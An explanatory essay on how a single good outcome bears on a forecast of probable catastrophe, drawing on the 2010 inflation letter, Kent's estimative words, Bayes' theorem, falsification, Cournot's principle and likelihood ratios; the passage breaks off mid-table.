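# What one good outcome shows about a forecast of probable catastrophe

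## What a forecast of probable catastrophe claims

A forecast of probable catastrophe is a claim that a disaster is more likely than not to happen by some date. People have made such forecasts about wars, famines, financial collapses, epidemics and artificial intelligence. Often the date passes without the disaster, and people then argue about what that shows. The argument belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and evidence, and much of it is about what a person commits to by stating a probability.

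Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent probability that a specific catastrophe will happen by a specific date, and another gives it 10 per cent. The date passes without the catastrophe. That counts here as a good outcome, whatever else went wrong in the meantime.

People draw three different conclusions from the good outcome. Some say it refutes the forecast, because the predicted disaster didn't happen. Others say the forecaster is vindicated, either because a 90 per cent chance of disaster explicitly left a one in ten chance of avoiding it, or because the warning helped prevent the disaster. Still others say the outcome doesn't count for or against the forecast, because both numbers allowed for either result and a single event cannot decide between them.

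All three verdicts turned up in a real dispute about inflation. In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. They opposed quantitative easing, the central bank's policy of buying bonds and other securities to push interest rates down, and wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" (text from the Hoover Institution). The Fed went ahead, and four years later inflation was still low. Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) reported that every signatory who commented stood by the letter. David Malpass, a former Treasury official, called it "correct as stated", and the historian Niall Ferguson said the risk was still there. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, critics such as Paul Krugman and Brad DeLong made fun of what they saw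 as a failed forecast of disaster.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can grade it

The signatories could all stand by the letter partly because its wording left them so much room. A forecast that other people can grade has an event, a deadline and a probability, plus any conditions under which it applies. The letter had a loosely described event and little else. A gradable version might have run like this: if the Federal Reserve carries out the purchases it has announced, there is a 70 per cent probability that the consumer price index will rise by more than 5 per cent over some twelve-month period ending before 31 December 2014. (The figures are only an illustration.)

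If that sentence said "risk" instead of giving a probability, it would fit any probability above zero. Ferguson used this defence when he told readers to note the word "risk" and the absence of a date. Leaving out a deadline also makes a forecast hard to disprove. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg News that core inflation would go above 2 per cent, though he didn't know when. No number of years with lower inflation could contradict that. He openly acknowledged the technique, saying, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date."

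A loosely defined event lets people choose the measure afterwards. Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, found plenty of inflation on Wall Street, if not at the checkout counter. The analyst Richard Bove objected that the consumer price index leaves out the prices of houses and bonds, which is where he thought the money had gone. They may well have been right about asset prices. But a reader in 2010 would have taken "inflation" to mean consumer prices, and a measure that someone picks after the date is a poor test of a claim made before it. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted the opposite order: people should agree in advance which observations would refute a theory, a demand that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces to his frustration with psychoanalysts, whose theories seemed to him to fit any behaviour whatever. (Probability claims gave Popper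 a difficulty of their own, which comes up in the next section.)

A forecast with an "if" in it is a conditional forecast, and the outcome tests it only if the condition is met. If the Fed had dropped its plan, low inflation would not have shown whether the warning was right. This becomes a serious complication when the condition is that nobody acts on the warning.

Forecasters are most tempted to be vague about the probability. Sherman Kent, a veteran of American intelligence analysis, gives the classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, he and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates issued a formal assessment that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". The assessment named an event and a deadline but gave no numerical probability. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the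 phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the rest of the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

No attack came in 1951. How far that counts for or against the assessment depends on which Board member's estimate is used, because members with nearly opposite expectations had approved the same sentence. The 90 per cent forecaster and the 10 per cent rival could both have accepted its wording.

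Kent's remedy was a table that tied words to odds. "Probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93, give or take about 6. On that scale the forecaster in the running example thinks the catastrophe almost certain, and the rival thinks it almost certainly won't happen. Some of Kent's colleagues hated the idea, and one complained that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. The complaint has some merit. Kent himself wanted to keep the bare word "possible" for important dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would at least make contingency plans. That seems a reasonable use of a vague word, as long as nobody later counts the statement as a successful or failed forecast.

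### Four things a good outcome might refute

Even with a precise forecast, "was it wrong?" can mean several things. A good outcome might be evidence against:

- the number, meaning the 90 per cent that the forecaster attached to this event;
- the reasoning that led to the number, such as a theory about how printing money raises prices;
- the reliability of the forecaster, meaning how far to trust their next number;
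- the advice that came with the forecast, such as "stop buying bonds" or "evacuate the valley".

A forecaster can reason well from one bad measurement and reach a bad number, or reach a sensible number through a silly argument. A forecaster's reliability can be judged only over many forecasts. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, gives the example of a good forecaster who says 17 per cent. The number is useful because the same person has said 17 per cent about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17 per cent of them happened. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and it hardly applies to a single forecast.

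Good advice about a precaution depends on its cost and effectiveness as well as on the probability of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $50 million. On average, it pays for itself whenever the probability of the loss is above 2 per cent. The forecaster who says 90 per cent and the rival who says 10 per cent should therefore both buy it. Even if a good outcome counted against the forecaster's 90 per cent, the case for the precaution would still hold. Conversely, advice to buy a precaution that does nothing is bad even if the probability is right.

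Much of the quarrelling over failed warnings comes from people moving between these four without noticing. The Big Questions' blog post *Letters and Numbers* (2014) asks whether the letter's signatories should apologise, and whether they should renounce everything they thought they knew about economics and start again. An apology would concern how they had behaved as forecasters. They would need to relearn economics only if the low inflation had refuted their whole theory. That needs a further argument, since a theory can survive a misjudgement about how banks or borrowers would behave in one unusual slump.

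The defenders argued in a similar way. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, answered Bloomberg News by pointing to the slow recovery and asking for evidence that the policy had worked. That is a fair challenge to the policy, and it is relevant to the letter's advice and to its separate claim that the purchases would not promote employment, but it doesn't support the warning about inflation. Critics who say there was no inflation and defenders who say the policy didn't help can both be right, because they are addressing different claims.

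### Credence and chance

A figure such as 90 per cent is also ambiguous because it could describe either the world or the person giving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical feature of some process that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Disputes about forecasts mostly involve the last two, which are called credence (a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) and chance (a probability that belongs to the process itself).

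The encyclopedia article *Probability and Chance* uses a hurricane to distinguish physical chance from people's confidence. The weather may make a hurricane very likely to strike, and people may also be confident that one will. But if the meteorologists have made a mistake, the chance can be very low while everyone remains confident.

One traditional way to measure a credence is by betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the event regards 90 cents as the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. The method is awkward for catastrophes because the winner may be unable to spend the payout. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

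Probability is harder to define for events that happen only once. If probability were just frequency, a coin tossed once and then destroyed would have had a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it was. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through endless series of trials, held that "the probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person. On his view, there is also no probability of a one-off catastrophe for a forecaster to get right or wrong. Other philosophers think of chance as a tendency in the set-up, which even a single trial can have.

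The Cosmos Institute essay uses this distinction to criticise "P(doom)", the slang term for someone's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. It argues that every such number is a credence and that credences need only be consistent with one another, so no outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30 per cent was wrong. This is the most general form of the "untouched" verdict. These numbers are credences, but only the most permissive school requires nothing more of credences than consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, many philosophers who treat probabilities as credences also require them to fit something outside the believer's mind. Frank Ramsey wanted them to match the proportion of cases in which the thing believed turns out true. David Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, under which someone who knows that the chance of an event is 0.3, and has no inside information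 about the result, should have a credence of 0.3 in it.

### Bayes' theorem with four urns

The standard account of how evidence should change a credence uses Bayes' theorem. The theorem is easiest to illustrate with balls in an urn, because we can count them.

Four urns look the same. One, the red-rich urn, holds 8 red balls and 2 white. Each of the other three holds 4 red and 6 white. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it without saying which urn.

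Once the urn is on the table, the chance of a red ball is either 0.8 or 0.4. An onlooker who doesn't know which has to take a weighted average: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. This is the right credence in red for somebody who knows only how the urns were filled, even though no urn gives red a chance of 0.5.

Now the ball comes out red. How confident should the onlooker be that it came from the red-rich urn? The credence before the draw, 0.25, is the prior. The probability that each hypothesis gave to what happened is that hypothesis's likelihood, here 0.8 for the red-rich urn and 0.4 for the others. The credence after taking the red ball into account is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

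P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The upright bar means "given". P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the 0.5 from before.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of red | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-rich urn | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One of the other three | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

One red ball raises the credence in the red-rich urn from 0.25 to 0.40. A white ball would have lowered it to 0.10, because the probability of drawing white is 0.2 from the red-rich urn and 0.6 from the other. If red raises the credence, white has to lower it, since, as the philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *The probabilistic turn*, an observation can support a hypothesis only if failing to make that observation would have counted against it.

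The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the draw, the odds on the red-rich urn are 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio, which is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by its rival's, is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2 to 3, which is the 0.40 in the table. If the ball is put back and a second draw from the same urn is also red, the odds double again to 4 to 3, a credence of about 0.57. Evidence can shift the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is the natural measure of the strength of evidence.

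"Likelihood" is easily misread, because in ordinary English it means the same as "probability". Sober gives the example of a noise in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there has a high likelihood, since bowling gremlins would certainly make a noise, but it is still improbable. People make the same mistake with medical tests. In Sober's example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is positive for 96 per cent of people who have it and 2 per cent of people who don't. The likelihood ratio is 48, so a positive result is strong evidence of the disease, yet a person who tests positive once has less than a 5 per cent probability of being ill. A second, independent positive result raises that probability to about 70 per cent.

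No evidence can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Sober notes that Bayesians therefore warn against assigning either number to any hypothesis that experience might bear on.

Frequentists, the main rival school in statistics, accept the theorem as mathematics but object to how people use it. They want every probability to rest on frequency data or on a well-tested theory, and a prior often rests on neither. The objection doesn't apply to the urns, since anyone can count four urns and see that one is red-rich. It is much stronger when the hypothesis concerns an event that has never happened.

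## Whether one outcome can contradict a probability

Anyone who distrusts priors may hope to do without them, because there is an older way of testing a claim that needs none. Work out what must happen if the claim is true, wait, and give the claim up if it doesn't happen. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens:

- If the claim is true, a certain thing happens.
- That thing doesn't happen.
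- So the claim is false.

Keith Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, illustrates modus tollens with the weather. If it is raining, there must be clouds. There are no clouds, so it isn't raining. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Popper based his account of science on this form of argument, because one black swan refutes "all swans are white" but no number of white swans can prove it.

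If a forecast says that a catastrophe *will* happen by some date, and the date passes without one, the forecast is false. This is strict falsification, in which an observation logically contradicts a claim, and it doesn't require priors or likelihoods. People who think that a good outcome refutes a 90 per cent forecast often make the same argument with "probably" added. They reason that if the forecast is right, the catastrophe will probably happen, and since it didn't happen, the forecast is probably wrong.

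### Why "probably" breaks the argument

That argument is bad, although it looks like a slightly weaker version of a good one. Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* shows why with a pack of cards. If the pack is normal and the draw is random, the probability of drawing the seven of hearts is 1 in 52, so it probably won't turn up. If it does, nobody would conclude that the pack is probably abnormal, since some card had to turn up and all of them were equally improbable.

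His roulette example is far more extreme. On a fair American wheel, the ball lands on double-zero once in 38 spins on average. Suppose 3,800 spins produce exactly 100 double-zeros, the number expected from a fair wheel. The probability of that exact sequence of results is still only (1/38)^100 × (37/38)^3700, or about 10^−201. Sober explains that probabilities multiply, so a theory that gives accurate probabilities for many separate events has to give a tiny probability to the whole string of them. If improbability were enough to reject a theory, we would have to reject every good probabilistic theory after enough observations.

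Pollard and Richardson suggested another version of this argument in 1987, and Cohen spelled it out in 1994. The first premise is that if a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress. The second is that this person is a member of Congress. The conclusion is that this person is probably not American. The first premise is true because Congress has only 535 voting members, but the conclusion is absurd because only Americans can sit in Congress.

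An improbable result need not even lower the credence that a hypothesis deserves. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet fetches one of two urns. In the first urn 2 per cent of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001 per cent are. A ball drawn from the urn he brings is white. That result was improbable if he brought the first urn, but it was 20,000 times less probable if he brought the second, so it is strong evidence for the first.

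Likewise, if one forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 per cent and another puts it at 99 per cent, a good outcome favours the first forecast over the second, although both forecasters thought it improbable. Sober concludes that evidence for or against a probabilistic hypothesis is always relative to some rival hypothesis. How much a good outcome counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is calculated in the next section.

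### Popper's admission and Widaman's reply

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper admitted that probability statements play a vital part in science and yet are "impervious to strict falsification". He thought this would at first look like an almost insuperable objection to his own method. A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, however lopsided, so no sequence can contradict the hypothesis that a coin is fair.

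In *Class 45*, a lecture on falsification, the statistician William Briggs uses "falsified" to mean shown to be certainly false, in the way that x + 2 = 7 rules out x = 2. By this definition, a model is falsified if it gives an event a probability of exactly 0 and the event happens, or a probability of exactly 1 and the event doesn't happen. No probability in between can be falsified, however small it is. Briggs adds that many forecasts that sound categorical are really probabilistic. When a forecaster announces that tomorrow's high will be 70°F, listeners allow for some error, so a high of 69 doesn't contradict what they took the forecaster to mean.

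This is logically correct. Briggs also says that falsifiability has never proved useful in practice, which is less convincing, because people can have good reasons to give up a claim that nothing has logically contradicted.

Widaman defends the probabilistic argument. He thinks its critics have put the "probably" in the wrong place. Researchers who test a theory, he says, claim that a result will occur if the theory is correct, not that it probably will. The uncertainty concerns the data, because an apparent result may be a fluke. So the argument should run: if the theory is correct, the result will occur; the result probably did not occur; so the theory is probably incorrect. He reworks the Congress example in the same way. Every member of Congress is an American. A visitor's passport shows signs of forgery, so the visitor is probably not an American. Therefore the visitor is probably not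 a member of Congress.

This is a good argument because a theory that guarantees a result can't be more probable than that result. If someone's credence in the result is 0.1, their credence in the theory can be at most 0.1.

But Widaman's version doesn't rescue the argument that Sober and Cohen attacked. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe has already put the "probably" in the first premise, and there is usually no doubt that the catastrophe didn't happen. Widaman's version would suit a case where someone flatly predicts a famine and people then argue over whether the shortages that followed amounted to one. His first premise looks too strong even in ordinary statistics, because a large difference between treated and untreated patients is improbable but still possible when a drug does nothing.

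Widaman concedes that a statistical test yields the probability of the data given the hypothesis, never the probability of the hypothesis given the data, and that a researcher who rejects a hypothesis may be wrong to do so. He ultimately argues that it is reasonable to reject a hypothesis that made the data very improbable, in favour of an acceptable alternative. This is a sensible policy, but it is not a deduction and has to be defended differently.

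### Russell's three-way forecast

Some forecasts of catastrophe include no probability. In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Bertrand Russell wrote that one of three things would have happened by the end of the century: human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would have ended; the world's population would have fallen catastrophically and the survivors would have returned to barbarism; or a single government would rule the world and hold a monopoly of all the major weapons of war.

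The forecast sets a deadline but gives no probabilities. It included world government as the way to avoid catastrophe, so it isn't quite a forecast of catastrophe. The Oxford researcher Stefan Schubert posted the passage on Twitter in 2021 as a prediction that had gone badly wrong, and UnHerd (2021) agreed that none of the three outcomes had occurred.

Russell qualified his forecast with the clause "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". He was therefore predicting that one of the three outcomes would happen if nothing quite unforeseeable did. Since none of the three happened, either Russell was wrong or something quite unforeseeable occurred, so their absence alone doesn't contradict the forecast. Without the clause, it would have refuted the forecast by modus tollens.

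UnHerd offered ten suggestions, some of them jokes, for what the unforeseeable thing could have been. One was that the threat of mutual destruction may have kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other. Others were that fewer countries acquired the weapons than people had feared in 1950, that the Soviet Union collapsed, and that in 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. UnHerd also suggested that people may have just muddled through, but wondered whether that was really unforeseeable.

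That doubt seems justified. Petrov's decision was unforeseeable in 1950, but anyone could have foreseen that two states able to destroy each other might decide not to. Russell was wrong unless "quite unforeseeable" includes both ordinary caution and good luck, in which case the clause covers every way the forecast could fail and he predicted nothing.

What he was wrong about was the list. He claimed that there were only three possibilities and there turned out to be at least one more. He didn't say how probable each of them was, so the outcome doesn't contradict someone who put the probability of nuclear war very high in 1950. A reader who accepted Russell's list and thought world government hopeless would have expected extinction or barbarism almost for certain. That reader now knows that the list was incomplete, but still doesn't know how dangerous the Cold War was. (Had human life ended,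 nobody would be around to check, which raises a separate problem for a later section.)

Widaman describes a general version of this, which he takes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions about the measurements, the circumstances and everything else being equal. If the prediction fails, we can infer by modus tollens that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Russell's clause was an explicit "everything else being equal" assumption.

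### What "not ruled out" is worth

The forecaster who put the probability of catastrophe at 90 per cent can truthfully say after the good outcome, "I never ruled it out." Briggs offers such a forecaster a stronger defence. When a model gives an event a tiny probability and the event happens, he writes, "If anything, the model is verified", because the model allowed for the event.

Suppose four people give probabilities of 1, 50, 90 and 99.9 per cent for the same catastrophe, and it doesn't happen. All four allowed for that outcome, so on Briggs's reading it verifies all four forecasts. The catastrophe would have verified them too, because nobody gave it a probability of 0. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent will be verified in this sense whatever happens, and everybody knows so beforehand. Such verification therefore can't support one of these forecasts over another. By Sober's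 test from the previous section, it can't support any of them, because no result would have counted against them.

"I never ruled it out" is therefore a complete answer to a critic who claims that the good outcome logically contradicts the forecast, but it gives no reason to think that 90 per cent was a good number. Defenders of failed warnings often treat a forecast that hasn't been refuted as vindicated, without noticing the difference. Briggs doesn't claim that his kind of verification settles how good a model is, and he uses scoring to judge that.

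### Rules for giving up a probability claim

People do give up probability claims because of what they observe. If a casino's wheel landed on double-zero 3,000 times in 3,800 spins, the manager would replace it, even though a fair wheel could logically produce that result. Treating a probability claim as refuted because it made the observed result very improbable is called practical rejection. Several people have proposed rules for it, and the rules lead to very different conclusions about a good outcome.

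The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop): Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, quotes the rule Popper adopted for deciding when a probability estimate has been falsified. He accepted that extremely improbable things may happen now and then, but he didn't count them as physical effects, because nobody can reproduce them at will. Under his rule, people must treat a probability estimate as falsified only when they find *reproducible* deviations from it. The statistician R. A. Fisher likewise denied that an isolated record of significant results was enough to establish a genuine effect.

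Mayo's account of kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, shows what reproducibility adds. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid. When Stanley Prusiner found protein but no nucleic acid in his preparations, he at first assumed he had made a mistake. But he kept getting the same result, and animal experiments eventually confirmed that the disease could spread in this form. It is still logically possible that nucleic acid is involved, but Mayo argues that people who kept insisting on it would have learned nothing more about this family of diseases.

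Nobody can rerun a one-off catastrophe, so under Popper's rule a single good outcome never refutes a probability below 100 per cent, whether the forecast was 60 per cent or 99.9 per cent. A repeated forecast is easier to contradict. Suppose someone forecasts a 90 per cent probability of catastrophe within the year, five years running, and no catastrophe comes. If the years are independent, the probability of five years without a catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 by the forecaster's own numbers.

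The philosopher Donald Gillies took up the problem from Popper and proposed a methodological rule for neglecting small probabilities under certain circumstances. He used the rule both for testing and for getting from the axioms of probability to the regularities that people observe. The rule can't apply everywhere, because every particular hand of cards is improbable, and people would have to deny that an honest dealer could deal any of them.

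One way to deal with this is to neglect a result only if it is much less probable than the other possible results. The seven of hearts fails that condition, because every other card was equally improbable. A good outcome after a 99.9 per cent forecast meets it, because the forecaster thought catastrophe 999 times as probable. The ratio is only 9 after a 90 per cent forecast and 1.5 after a 60 per cent forecast, and the restriction sets no minimum ratio.

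### Cournot's principle

An older rule of this type is named after Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician. Under Cournot's principle, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot’s Principle to Market Efficiency*, traces the idea back to Jacob Bernoulli, who in 1713 treated very high probabilities as "moral certainty". Cournot's own example, from 1843, was a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but which nobody will ever see.

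Some of the principle's supporters thought it was the only link between probability theory and the world. Émile Borel and Paul Lévy held that probabilities start out subjective and become objective only when they come close enough to 0 or 1. This partly answers the Cosmos Institute's complaint that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30 per cent to be wrong. Borel and Lévy could agree about 30 per cent, and about 60 or 70, but a P(doom) of 99.9999 per cent would be a claim about the world that a single outcome could test.

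Maurice Fréchet distinguished two forms of the principle. In the strong form, the improbable event will not happen on this particular trial. In the weak form, such events happen very rarely over many trials. Borel, Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, took the strong form, while Fréchet and the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov preferred the weak one.

The weak form is easier to believe because it avoids what the British logician John Venn thought was a common mistake, assuming that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all. But it is no use for judging a single catastrophe, because something that happens rarely may still have happened this time. Shafer argues that supporters of the weak form also need the strong form, because anyone who estimates a probability from an observed frequency relies on the strong form to assume that what usually happens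 has happened in that particular set of data.

The strong form needs a threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 is morally certain, which makes 1 in 10,000 the largest probability one may neglect. Borel set the threshold lower, at 1 in a million on the human scale, 10^−15 on the scale of the earth and 10^−50 on the scale of the cosmos. The convention associated with Fisher is far looser. Researchers commonly reject a hypothesis if it gave results at least as extreme as theirs a probability below 5 per cent, or below 1 per cent for a stricter test.

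| Probability given to the catastrophe | Probability left for a good outcome | Fisher's 5 per cent | Stricter 1 per cent | Buffon's 1 in 10,000 | Borel's 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | stands | stands | stands | stands |
| 90% | 10% | stands | stands | stands | stands |
| 95% | 5% | borderline | stands | stands | stands |
| 99% | 1% | rejected | borderline | stands | stands |
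| 99.9% | 0.1% | rejected | rejected | stands | stands |

Popper's rule and the weak form of Cournot's principle would add two more columns with "stands" in every row.

One good outcome does not refute the 90 per cent forecast from the running example under any test in the table. Even the loosest threshold rules out only forecasts of around 95 per cent or higher. Buffon's threshold rules out only those above 99.99 per cent, and Borel's human scale only those above 99.9999 per cent, which is an extraordinary degree of confidence about anything as complicated as a war or an epidemic. So one good outcome does not refute most real forecasts of probable catastrophe. Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast good, though, because the same outcome can still be strong evidence in favour of a rival forecast.

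### The lottery paradox

Cournot's principle has gone out of fashion. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy", and the usual objection is the lottery paradox. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, gives the example of an old French lottery that drew 5 numbers out of 90. Each of the 43,949,268 possible combinations has a probability far below Borel's 1 in a million, so each is practically certain not to come up, yet one of them comes up at every draw.

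A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery raises the same problem. With a threshold of 95 per cent, each ticket in a lottery of 20 is "practically certain" to lose, yet one of them wins. With Borel's threshold, the same thing happens in a lottery of a million tickets. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Galvan, 2024), a recent attempt to restate the principle rigorously, requires that any two practically certain events be able to happen together, and adds that the same ought to hold for any three. No threshold below 100 per cent can guarantee this for every number of events.

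The traditional reply is in the phrase "singled out in advance". Before the draw, someone names one combination and treats it as practically certain to lose. That person will almost always be right. After the draw, the winning combination's low probability is no reason to suspect the lottery if nobody had named it. Shafer builds on this. Every probability is a forecast, he suggests, but people should treat only a few high probabilities as predictions, and these must be simple and must come before the event. Nobody can make five billion predictions, which is roughly the number of possible draws if the order of the numbers matters. (His definition of "simple" relies on testing by betting, which comes up in the next section.)

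The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected all prediction. In his view, a forecaster acknowledges uncertainty, while someone who predicts only pretends to know. A forecaster who said 90 per cent could cite de Finetti and claim never to have predicted anything. That defence is awkward for someone who told a government that disaster was almost certain and wanted the government to act accordingly.

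Naming the event in advance mostly answers the paradox for forecasts of catastrophe. The forecaster named the event and the date, so everybody knew beforehand what would count as a good outcome. There are also only two possible results, rather than 44 million combinations. A critic could bring the paradox back by describing the good outcome in full afterwards, including every near miss and lucky decision. But that exact history had a negligible probability on *any* forecast, so its improbability is no argument against a particular one.

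Naming a result in advance doesn't fully explain why an improbable result should count. Suppose a stranger announces the seven of hearts and then draws it. Onlookers will suspect a trick, although they suspected nothing when the same card came up unannounced. With a normal pack, its probability was 1 in 52 both times. But after the announcement, a rival explanation, that the pack is rigged, makes the seven of hearts much more likely than the other cards.

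Sober describes something similar with 1,000 tosses of a coin. A large number of tails favours the hypothesis that the coin is fair over a bias towards heads, but counts against it if the alternative is a bias towards tails. The obvious rival explanation for a good outcome is that the danger was small, so it is usually reasonable to reject a 99.9 per cent forecast in practice, and Royall's urns do little to defend the forecast.

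### Arbitrary thresholds and unlucky forecasters

Probability theory does not set a threshold, such as 5 per cent or 1 in 10,000, below which an outcome contradicts a forecast. Galvan treats "close to 1" as a vague expression and puts the cut-off somewhere between 2/3 and 1 − 10^−30. If the cut-off is 2/3, a catastrophe forecast at 90 per cent counts as practically certain, and a good outcome refutes the forecast. A cut-off of 1 − 10^−30 would limit refutation to forecasts made with more confidence than any reasonable person has had.

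Fixed thresholds also treat nearly identical forecasts differently. Under the 5 per cent rule, a good outcome refutes a forecast of 95.1 per cent but not one of 94.9 per cent, though nobody could have evidence precise enough to choose between them. A forecaster who knows the rule can avoid refutation by saying 94 per cent.

These drawbacks are real but not decisive. Legal limits on drivers' blood alcohol are arbitrary in the same way, and they are still useful. According to Shafer, statisticians around 1900 commonly accepted that you have to decide what will count as practical certainty before you can apply probability theory at all.

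Choosing a threshold is a trade-off between rejecting good forecasts and keeping bad ones. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 99 per cent. Under the 5 per cent rule, a critic will wrongly reject that forecast one time in a hundred. Now suppose the true chance is 10 per cent and an overconfident forecaster says 99. Under the same rule, the critic will rightly reject the forecast nine times in ten, but under Buffon's rule the critic will never reject it. Which rule is better depends on which mistake one is more worried about. Calling a forecast "refuted" therefore involves a decision about the threshold as well as an observation of the outcome. People should agree on the threshold before the deadline, because once the outcome is known, critics and defenders can each choose one that favours their side.

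Applying the 5 per cent rule to many forecasts creates a further difficulty. If 100 forecasters each give 99 per cent to a different catastrophe, the catastrophes are independent, and 99 per cent is correct for each, then on average one catastrophe will not happen. The probability of at least one good outcome is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A critic using the rule will therefore probably reject at least one forecast, even though all 100 were equally good.

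The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of forecasts. For 100 forecasts, 5 per cent becomes 0.05 per cent, and a good outcome contradicts only a forecast that put the probability of catastrophe above 99.95 per cent. The biologist Richard Dawkins reasoned similarly about the origin of life. He would reject any theory that gave life on earth a probability lower than 1 in N, where N is the number of suitable planets. He put N at up to 100 billion billion. An event of probability 1 in N should happen about once among N planets.

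Sober objects that suitable planets may differ from one another, so the average probability across all of them needn't be the probability on Earth. Forecasts differ too, and knowing how many should fail by luck doesn't tell us which ones did. A careless forecaster can therefore blame luck, just as an unlucky one can.

It is also hard to say what N should be for forecasts. The sensible figure seems to be the number of forecasts the critic looked through before choosing this one. If the critic picked one forecast in advance and waited for the date, N is 1 and no correction is needed. If the critic searched a century of newspapers for alarming predictions, N is large, even if readers see only one of them. N makes no difference to whether the claims on Russell's list were wrong, because a categorical claim that turns out false is false however anyone found it. But it does matter to anyone who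 uses Russell as an example of how badly intellectuals predict.

The remedy also doesn't apply when 100 forecasters all give 99 per cent to the *same* catastrophe, because they share a single outcome. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, bad luck is no more plausible an excuse for them than it would be for one forecaster.

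## How strongly one good outcome counts against a high forecast

A good outcome can't contradict a 90 per cent forecast of catastrophe, but it can favour a rival forecast. If both forecasts give precise probabilities for the same event, anyone can calculate how strongly the outcome favours the rival with one line of arithmetic.

### The law of likelihood

The arithmetic rests on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1965. Under this law, an observation supports one hypothesis over a rival if it was more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. In *Likelihood* (1972), a review of a book by A. W. F. Edwards, Hacking called Edwards the first scientist to write a systematic monograph basing statistics on this idea. Royall and Sober later defended the approach. Likelihoodists want statisticians to report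 likelihood ratios and leave out priors that nobody can justify objectively.

As with the valet's urns, it doesn't matter under this law how improbable the outcome was in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that if one observation is 1,000 times less probable than another under each hypothesis, the two are equally strong evidence.

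The law also requires a specific rival hypothesis, and "the 90 per cent forecast is wrong" is too vague. The chance of catastrophe might have been 10 per cent, which would make the good outcome much more probable than the forecaster thought, or 99 per cent, which would make it much less probable. Someone who gives those two alternatives equal weight gets an average likelihood of (0.9 + 0.01) / 2, or about 0.46. This is higher than the 0.1 implied by the forecast, so the good outcome counts against the forecast. Someone who is almost certain that the chance was 99 per cent if it wasn't 90 gets an average close to 0.01, so the same outcome supports the forecast. Likelihoodists accept only hypotheses that give the observation a precise probability, because otherwise the likelihood would depend on the prior probabilities used as weights.

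### Nine to one

In the running example, the good outcome had a probability of 0.1 if the chance of catastrophe was 90 per cent, and 0.9 if the chance was 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the good outcome favours the 10 per cent forecast by 9 to 1.

What an onlooker should now believe depends on where they started. Suppose they are sure that one of the two forecasts gave the true chance. Their odds on the 90 per cent forecast fall by a factor of 9:

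| Credence in the 90 per cent forecast before the date | Odds before | Odds after a good outcome | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
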